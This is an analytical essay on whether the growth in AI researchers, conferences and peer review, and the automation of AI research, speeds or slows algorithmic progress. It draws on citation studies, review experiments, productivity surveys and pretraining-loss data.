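### Research that stays inside companies

Conferences can spread only what researchers are free to discuss. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 91.6% of notable AI models in 2025, and universities produced one. Companies have also become less open about how they build their models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Such a rule would probably have covered the transformer paper in 2017, and other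 teams would then have first read it at about the time it was presented at a conference.

If efficiency doubles every nine months and everyone outside a company learns of its methods six months late, outsiders work with methods about 63% as efficient as the company's own. The delay puts them behind but doesn't necessarily slow their rate of improvement. Permanent secrecy would do more damage because outsiders would have to rediscover each method. Conferences could then keep growing while contributing less and less to the most capable models.

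Secrets get out, however, because employees change companies and take what they know with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, several of them to found AI companies. Chinese developers also publish methods that American ones keep secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and a paper describing the training, so anyone could build on the method.

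These cases are good evidence that ideas spread despite secrecy, at least when rivals can work them out from a finished product. But conferences may have played no part in them. DeepSeek published its paper online, and engineers can take ideas from one company to another without attending NeurIPS. The more easily ideas spread in these other ways, the less the pace of AI should depend on whether 13,000 or 26,000 people attend a conference.

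Hiring is a partial exception, since some moves between companies begin with a conversation at a conference. Employees may also say more in private than their employers allow them to publish, as the biologists did about microRNAs. A researcher who learns that a rival has made an approach work can save months, even without details. Such exchanges leave few records, so Teplitskiy and colleagues' citation-based method would miss them.

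### What NeurIPS could reveal in 2026

The 2026 conference is split between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, which might make it possible to separate the effect of meeting from other influences. Researchers in different cities publish in the same proceedings but can't run into one another, so an analyst could compare later collaboration between people at the same site with collaboration across sites. But people tend to choose the nearest city, and researchers at the Paris site are more likely to work together anyway because many of them live in Europe. The analyst could reduce this bias by checking whether the same kinds of pairs collaborated as often after earlier conferences that had a single site.

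In March 2026 a dispute over the wording of NeurIPS's sanctions rules led to a Chinese boycott. If many Chinese researchers stay away, an analyst could compare their later collaborations and citations with those of colleagues who still take part. But a boycott is much harder to interpret than the hurricane, which affected everyone on a finished programme. People choose whether to join a boycott, and those with the most foreign collaborators may be the least willing. Political tension could also reduce cooperation between Chinese and American researchers even if they all attended. And people who avoid NeurIPS can send their papers to another conference, whereas the political scientists had no time to find an alternative.

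The best comparison would come from a conference that runs out of places. Most places that aren't guaranteed go to whoever registers first, so someone who registered an hour too late probably differs little from someone who bought one of the last tickets. Comparing these two groups would be close to an experiment, and choosing people from the waiting list by lottery would make it a true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in collaboration like the one Campos and colleagues found, from 15.6% to 13.2%, the organisers would need about 3,400 people in each group. AI researchers publish faster than political scientists, so a count of new joint papers posted online could begin in December 2027, a year after the meeting.

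## Does a crowded field move more slowly?

Growth can harm a research field in several ways. Good ideas may go unread because too many papers appear at once. New recruits may be less able than the people already there, or may take jobs that others would have had. Reviewers may get more papers than they can judge properly. In the law of idea production, each of these effects either lowers λ, the crowding parameter, or makes useful research effort grow more slowly than the number of researchers. Researchers have measured the strain on peer review in AI, but the best evidence on attention, ability and displacement comes from other sciences.

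### The cost of halving λ

Loop strength equals λη/β, so it halves when λ falls from 1 to 0.5. The effect on growth can be much larger. The table assumes that β is 0.5, η is 0.4 and outside causes add 10% a year to the number of researchers.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 2 | 1 |
| Loop strength | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Long-run growth in researcher numbers | 50% a year | 17% a year |
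| Long-run growth in efficiency | 100% a year | 17% a year |

Efficiency grows only a sixth as fast, because each extra researcher contributes less and the slower progress attracts fewer researchers. The reduction is smaller when the loop is weak. For hiring at OpenAI, halving λ would lower the upper limit on loop strength from 0.24 to 0.12, so the total effect of a hiring scheme would shrink only slightly.

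Published estimates of r for AI already include some crowding, because duplicated work slowed the progress they measure. Subtracting crowding from those estimates would count it twice, so a forecast needs a further deduction only if crowding is getting worse.

### Do famous papers crowd out new ones?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected large fields to change more slowly for two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, which pushes authors to build on famous papers. New ideas that arrive too quickly also compete for attention before any of them can spread. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where a grain dropped on its own can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but sand poured quickly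 causes many small slides that interfere with one another.

The citation data fit these expectations. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject and compared each year's ranking with the next year's. The correlation was 0.25 for subjects that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those that published 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The least-cited half's share of citations fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

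They also used the disruption index, which compares the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references with the number that cite both it and at least one of them. A paper scores above zero, and counts as disruptive, if the first number is larger. "Highly disruptive" means a score in the top 5%. The table converts their percentages into numbers of papers.

| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive | Highly disruptive |
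|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 (49%) | 88 (8.8%) |
| 10,000 | 2,700 (27%) | 360 (3.6%) |
| 100,000 | 13,000 (13%) | 600 (0.6%) |

When a field publishes 100 times as many papers, it publishes 27 times as many disruptive ones but only seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers were proportional to the number of researchers, and disruptive papers to discoveries, λ would be about 0.7 for disruptive papers and 0.4 for highly disruptive ones. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers a year, λ for highly disruptive papers would be only 0.2, so crowding would get worse as a field grows.

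These values are probably too low, because the index has a known weakness. *Displacing Science* (2024) cites several critiques that attribute the apparent decline in disruption to citation inflation or faulty data. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper also has a 2% chance of citing each of its references. If the paper has 10 references, 82% of those who cite it will cite none of them, and it counts as disruptive. If it has 50, only 36% will, and the same paper counts as a development of earlier work, even though reading habits are the same. Reference lists have become longer while fields have grown, so some of the fall in the table may be unrelated to attention.

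The figures on citation shares don't depend on the index, but unequal citations needn't mean slow progress. If a few methods really are the best, everyone should cite them. However, *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact*, a 2023 study of physics papers, suggests that readers do miss things. The link between how disruptive a paper is and how often it is cited was weaker in larger fields.

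Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. In their *Supplementary Information*, they consider whether a field's age explains the pattern, since a young field may explore widely, settle on fruitful ideas and then grow because of them. Field size still had a significant effect after they controlled for the passage of time. Experienced researchers also cited famous papers more often as their fields grew, so the change can't come only from newcomers with different habits.

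AI is one of the ten large subjects in Chu and Evans's plots, but their predictions combine many fields, and AI's recent history looks like an exception. The transformer replaced the LSTM in language models within a few years of 2017. *Below the Surface* (2026), which draws on Chu and Evans to argue that the growth of science may be unhealthy, still lists AI among the fields with recent paradigm-changing advances. A blog post on their findings, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), names deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as exceptions, because individual researchers or small laboratories can check such tools themselves. If a training method reaches the same score with half the compute, researchers can be persuaded to use it even if its author isn't famous.

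But Chu and Evans also predict that the few papers that succeed in a large field will rise quickly. Their regression implies that papers that eventually join the most-cited 0.1% take a median of nine years to get there in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field that publishes 100,000. The transformer has also kept its place for nine years while the number of AI papers has grown enormously. It may be entrenched, or it may be hard to beat. The argument about easy checking is weakest for methods that help only in large models, since small laboratories can't test those. Overall, I expect attention to lower λ in AI by less than the table implies, but nobody has measured by how much.

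### Are later recruits less able?

If the most capable people enter research first, each wave of expansion brings in people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled. Together, these changes imply that effective research effort per worker in the economy rose to only about 1.5 times its 1960 level, so headcount greatly overstates the growth in effort.

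Ekerdt and Wu had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from pay. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Pay had also become more unequal among researchers since 1960, as would be expected if the profession had taken in a wider range of people. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline in average ability to the expansion of college education, while research became slightly more selective among graduates.

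The estimate assumes that pay reflects ability and, for the earlier decades, that the distribution of talent has a particular shape. A later appendix to the same paper (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) offers a separate check by comparing inventors according to the decade of their first patent. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations to their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this may not mean lower ability, because inventors may now have to learn more before they can contribute, and so gain less from their first years of experience.

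They also cite clearer causal evidence from Denmark, which expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002. The average IQ of new doctoral students then dropped substantially.

AI may not follow this pattern. Doctoral programmes in computing have had many more applicants and fewer places since 2022, so the average entrant may well be stronger. High pay also attracts able physicists and mathematicians who would once have stayed in their own subjects. But conference submissions suggest that the average entrant has become weaker. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers rejected about a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors did review. The figures are rough, because a quarter of the papers with no qualified author would be about 980, but ICLR (2026) reported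 only 779 rejections without review in total. The lower acceptance rate could be due to inexperience as easily as lower ability, and many of these authors will improve.

Dilution also ends when a field stops taking a growing share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating this temporary effect from the permanent difficulty of finding ideas makes predicted long-run economic growth 1.85 times as high. For AI, an r estimated from headcounts during a hiring boom may be too low for the period after hiring slows.

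### The Soviet mathematicians

Even very able newcomers may add little if jobs and funding don't grow with them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked almost separately for decades and had specialised in different subjects. Few people on either side expected the separation to end, so the Americans had not chosen their subjects with the newcomers in mind.

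Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used the collapse as a natural experiment. They measured how closely the subjects of each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix, then compared publication records before and after 1992. An American whose work matched the Soviet mix perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work had no correlation with it. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output of 6.8.

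The most exposed Americans also wrote about a fifth fewer papers in the top 10% by citations. Perfect overlap raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing in a given year by about 50%, and the effect was much stronger in the first ten years of a career. Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés neither lost nor gained highly cited papers.

The 336 émigrés in the United States averaged 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, four times the American average. Their papers roughly made up for the fall in the Americans' output, so total output in the United States hardly changed, which implies a λ close to zero when places are fixed. Borjas and Doran note that federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in the 1990s. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle, and all of them refused.

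This result probably understates what the émigrés added to mathematics. The number of papers can't rise much if journals don't print more pages, however much mathematicians discover. Some benefits also came in the next generation, since the émigrés' students published more over their careers than other students at the same institutions. But students of American advisers who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

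New researchers are less likely to displace others when jobs and publication slots are growing, as they mostly have been in AI. Leading companies have added staff rapidly, and conferences accept a roughly constant share of submissions, so they accept more papers as submissions rise. Displacement is more likely in universities, where doctoral places and professorships are scarce, and wherever researchers compete for the same chips. Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled in a decade, while systems and theory, two other areas of computer science, lost faculty between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that AI may be drawing people away from these areas, though one year's fall is weak evidence. AI depends on work in both, so such moves would add to its headcount while slowing some of the research it relies on.

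### Has peer review become less reliable?

Conferences are supposed to direct readers to the best work, and two experiments at NeurIPS have tested how consistently they select it. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same 166 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014.

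| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In both 2014 and 2021, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its reviews again. The figures show no rise in disagreement between those years, though the 2014 sample was too small to rule out an increase of up to about four percentage points. Many of the disputed papers were close calls. If a decision that the committee marked as borderline counts as agreeing with the neighbouring decision, disagreement in 2021 falls to 16.0%.

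The committees agreed least about the papers they thought best. One chose 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. This is a problem for one remedy that Chu and Evans propose, a clearer hierarchy of journals in which the most prestigious devote space to unconventional work. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary.

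*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) extended the question to ICLR, where submissions rose about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025. Huang used public scores to estimate how much of the variation came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. Disagreement between the committees rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which was not statistically significant. With two reviewers per paper in every year, the rise was a significant 0.62 points, but including withdrawn papers reduced it to 0.21 points, which was not significant. The method also produced too little disagreement when checked against the 2021 experiment. Still, Huang's results, like those from NeurIPS, indicate that reviews were noisy all along and that growth had not clearly made them noisier by 2025.

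Reviewing has become harder to manage since then. Submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a shared service for language-processing conferences, rose 62%, from 10,518 in January 2026 to 17,087 in May. The number of reviewers rose only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636, according to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviews, went from 1,415 to 1,424, so each had 12 papers instead of 7.4. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions. They called it a luxury problem, saying "the community is simply too productive by present research standards". Part of the rise in submissions may be seasonal, because some review cycles attract more papers than others.

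A larger field has more papers to review but also more reviewers, so size alone doesn't increase each reviewer's load. The load rises if people write more papers each, or if so many are new that few can review. Suppose it takes two years to become a qualified reviewer. Then about 67% of members are qualified in a field that doubles every 3.5 years, but only 37% in one that doubles every 1.4 years, so each reviewer in the faster-growing field has nearly twice as much to review. Overload from newcomers depends on the rate of growth, so it would ease if growth slowed.

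Reviewing takes little of researchers' time so far. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, or 4.2 each. If a review takes four hours, each reviewer spent 17 hours, less than 1% of a working year. Reviewing for five such conferences would take about 4%. A loss of that size would barely change λ.

Worse reviewing could harm the field by distorting careers, because universities and companies use acceptances to choose students and staff. If chance decides half of those acceptances, some able people will leave while weaker ones stay. I know of no study that measures this in AI. Worse reviewing probably has less effect on the spread of ideas, because researchers usually post papers online before review.

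Chen and colleagues argue that the whole conference model is unsustainable. They propose reviewing papers continuously and letting authors present them at regional meetings linked online. AI research now often stays current for less than seven months, they write, so an annual conference can present results that are already out of date. They also estimate that flights to NeurIPS 2024 produced over 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and found that more than 71% of posts about conferences in 405 Reddit discussions were negative. People who are content with a conference have less reason to post about it, so the Reddit result is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Delay and emissions may be good reasons to change conferences, but neither shows that AI is improving more slowly.

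### Papers written with AI

Authors can now produce papers faster than others can check them. NeurIPS (2026) tested submissions to its position paper track, which publishes arguments rather than experiments, with a commercial program that detects AI-written text. The program splits a paper into passages of about 300 words and judges each one. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 2026 submissions, up from 8.2% in 2025. In a separate track for datasets and evaluations, the share of papers with at least half their passages flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. As a check, the organisers ran the program on 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none had half or more of its passages flagged.

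The 28.2% figure depends on the method. It fell to 2.2% with passages of about 100 words, but the program then did not flag every passage in ten test papers that ChatGPT had written. The organisers had required authors to write the papers substantially themselves. They rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123.

A paper written with AI may still report good research, so these figures don't measure bad science. But AI writing makes paper counts an even less reliable proxy for researcher numbers. Checking papers also takes people's time. ICLR rejected papers that cited publications that don't exist, and at least three people examined each suspected case. Reviewers use AI too. Huang cites an estimate that language models had substantially altered 10.6% of the text of ICLR's 2024 reviews. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun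 with AI Peer Review* (2025), Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University publicly asked for help because he suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission.

Conferences have responded by limiting submissions and requiring authors to review. For 2026, ICLR required anyone who was an author on three or more papers to review at least six. For 2027, it allows each author at most 20 papers, only one of which may have no qualified reviewer among its authors, and it rejects any excess at random. The 20-paper limit will remove few papers, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026. The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer could matter more, because about 40% of those papers came from authors who had submitted several of them. It would have affected up to 8% of submissions in 2026. ICLR acknowledges that the limits encourage newcomers to list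 as an author an established researcher who did none of the work, which would make author lists a less reliable count of researchers.

These changes can badly distort estimates of r. Suppose submissions triple in a year, as ICLR's probably will for 2027, while the number of researchers grows by 20% and efficiency doubles. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of researchers gives an r of 3.8. Dividing it by that of submissions gives 0.6, which would wrongly suggest that the field had become severely crowded. If stricter limits cut submissions by a fifth the following year while researchers and efficiency kept growing at the same rates, the calculation using submissions would give a negative r, implying that AI improved because people left the field.

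## Does the number of human researchers still matter now that AI does research?

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) credits them with meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. This creates a second feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, even if nobody joins the field. A company with enough chips can start another copy of an AI system almost at once, while a human recruit takes years to train.

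### A workforce that grows with efficiency

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems did all the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Better methods would let each copy run on less computing power, so the same chips could run more copies, which would find further improvements sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

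Suppose the AI systems doing research write two papers a month in total, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes two papers. After that doubling, twice as many copies of them fit on the same chips, and they write four papers a month. The table compares a field in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before with a field in which it takes one and a half times as many.

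| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written a month | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Papers needed, first field | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Months taken, first field | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Papers needed, second field | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Months taken, second field | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Growth slows down in the first field and accelerates in the second. Because the workforce doubles each time, growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If the second field had relied on a fixed number of people writing two papers a month, its doublings would have taken 1, 1.5 and 2.3 months, so it would have slowed down too.

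In the law of idea production, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% more AI researchers but at most about 0.2% more human researchers. For AI researchers, the strength of the loop therefore equals r, the returns to research, which is about 0.6 in the first field and 1.7 in the second. Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Forethought judged that it was probably above 1 and that fully automated research would therefore accelerate.

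The argument depends on models needing less compute to run as well as to train, since the compute needed to run a model determines how many copies fit on the chips. Forethought estimated that both kinds of efficiency doubled about every six months for language models. Training each new generation can also take months, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. Forethought thinks better methods could shorten training runs and experiments enough for the acceleration to continue.

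### How much AI would have to help

People still do part of the research, so doubling efficiency doesn't yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three elasticities:

loop strength = returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability

They set the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. A model trained with 2.7 times as much computing power scores about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency has the same effect. Doubling efficiency therefore raises the score by about 4.5 points.

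Nobody has measured how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large the effect would have to be for the loop to reach a strength of 1. Each point would have to raise productivity by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to reach 1, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

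The observed gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A METR survey of technical workers found smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies the same calculation to each figure.

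| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold (needed for self-sustaining acceleration) | 17% | 1 |

(The last row shows 17% instead of 15% because the gains compound.)

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Counting lines of code avoids the first problem but not the second. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers became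 more than twice as productive, but far less than eight times.

The result also depends on how much research needs computing power. If people were the only input, the paper-based estimate of r for language models (1.9) would apply, and making people four times as productive would give a loop strength of 1.07, just enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI give people a weight of one third and put r at 0.96. On those figures, the same productivity gain raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, and the loop strength is 0.18. The spending data favour the second calculation, but the two results differ so much that the comparison of 9% with 15% is only rough.

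### Will the loop get stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. AI is also getting better at the parts of research that depend on judgement. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its researchers', models released in 2025 made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

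Their cost-based formula gives another reason. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by γ, the value of a one-point improvement in a model relative to running more copies of it. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30% more copies. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, an extra point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. For an extra point to raise it by 15%, running AI would have to take up between half and all of the budget. Companies don't publish this share, but it is probably growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

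Cheap improvements may run out, however. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric ...* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost the volunteers about $2,500 in working time, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while METR's estimate implies that $10,000 of human work would gain about 4%. AI was cheaper only for budgets below $3,300 at most. The estimated cost of human work is very uncertain, and newer models might do better.

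AI might also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They think AI is likely to help most where people can easily check results, so it may run out of improvements there while harder problems, such as finding new model designs, still need people.

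### The work AI leaves to people

Partial automation can make each additional researcher matter more. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, eight for writing code and two for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the coding almost instantly, the researcher can finish about five projects in those ten days. Each new recruit then adds about five times as many projects as before, provided there are enough chips for the experiments. A recruit's contribution falls sharply only when AI can also do the other two days of work.

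Researchers disagree about how far AI has got through those last two days. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters overestimate it because they rely on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts had predicted. If Naam is right, the number of human researchers will matter for longer than benchmark scores suggest.

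### Loops that reinforce one another

AI that does research also affects chips and the wider economy, and improvements there feed back into AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) gives a general model of such feedback networks. Cunningham and colleagues describe the model as a table of how strongly each input, such as algorithmic efficiency, computing power or data, speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network, is above 1.

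Growth in a network can accelerate even if none of its parts could accelerate alone. Suppose that 1% higher algorithmic efficiency raises the yearly gain in efficiency by 0.7%, and 1% more computing power raises the yearly addition to computing power by 0.6%. Both figures are below 1, so growth in each would slow down if the other stayed constant. But efficiency also helps to pay for chips, and chips help to find better methods. Growth accelerates if the product of these two cross-effects exceeds (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12. Two cross-effects of 0.4 are enough because their product is 0.16, but two of 0.3 give only 0.09.

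A weak loop through AI researchers could therefore still tip the whole system into acceleration. Some paths bypass research. For example, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. If that path were strong enough, the number of human researchers would hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the whole economy to work more slowly than the one through research, although the same process is already under way inside AI companies, whose revenue pays for computing power.

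### The speed-up of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict code from the company that they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

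In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects measured progress to slow as loss approaches its unknown minimum, so the speed-up is more striking than the change in slope alone suggests.

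METR studied progress at Anthropic and found a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that, by METR's estimate, greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Without it, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before, and hiring and all other causes together would account for that remaining increase. These figures are hard to check because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

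### Could hiring explain it?

Human headcount almost certainly didn't grow fast enough to explain OpenAI's curve. Assuming loss falls in proportion to the rate of discovery, a sevenfold speed-up would need seven times as many researchers if they never duplicated one another's work, and about 16 times as many if λ is 0.7. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from late 2022 to 2025. At that pace, even a sevenfold increase takes more than two years, but the break in the curve happened within months.

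The timing of the hiring also doesn't fit. OpenAI's staff had been growing at that pace since late 2022, and its loss barely changed for most of that time. Hiring at Anthropic did not speed up either. Steady growth in the number of researchers can't explain a sudden speed-up.

OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. The pseudonymous commenter gw gives a more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, along with computing power it had not yet been able to use. On this account, much of the progress came from work people did in 2024 and 2025, which a count of researchers in 2026 would miss.

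Averaging over the whole period makes the break look less dramatic. Loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model that scored 0.76. That is about twice the rate Cotra and colleagues found before the break and less than a third of the rate after it. If gw is right, this long-run average is a better guide to the pace of research than the rate before or after the break.

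The curve also leaves out much of what improved before 2026. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, but its score was 137, below o3's (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, 2026). Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore be a shift of effort from reinforcement learning back to pre-training. Two broader capability indexes, including the ECI, show no matching break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

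The shape of the curve could also be an artefact of measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz describes this concern, which Toby Ord raised, but doubts it. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison of those early models.

Davidson (2026) concludes from the Anthropic study, in *Updates from METR report*, that a shortage of chips does not yet make extra research labour almost worthless, though the shortage could begin to matter later. In that study, AI made research labour grow much faster while growth in computing power did not speed up, and progress still roughly doubled. Davidson also thinks some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while. He considers self-sustaining acceleration more likely than before,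 but thinks the question "still could go either way".

### Work that can't be divided

The toy example assumes that twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers, human or artificial, help only as fast as people can find ways to divide the work. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it has, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

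AI research is also hard to speed up by doing more work in parallel. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each one. A million AI systems doing research would also have to avoid repeating one another's experiments and combine their results, which human researchers do through journals, conferences and shared code. Copies of an AI system have an advantage because they can exchange complete records of their work without years of training. But copies of one model also share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

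He therefore treats methods for dividing work as a separate technology that sets a ceiling on how many researchers a field can use at once. Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents are one such method. The table adds a ceiling to the field that accelerated in the toy example, and this ceiling rises by a fixed multiple each time efficiency doubles.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Months for 2nd doubling | Months for 5th doubling | Outcome |
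|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 0.75 | 0.32 | Accelerates as before |
| 1.7-fold | 0.88 | 0.61 | Accelerates more slowly |
| 1.5-fold | 1 | 1 | Grows at a steady rate |
| 1.2-fold | 1.25 | 2.4 | Slows down |

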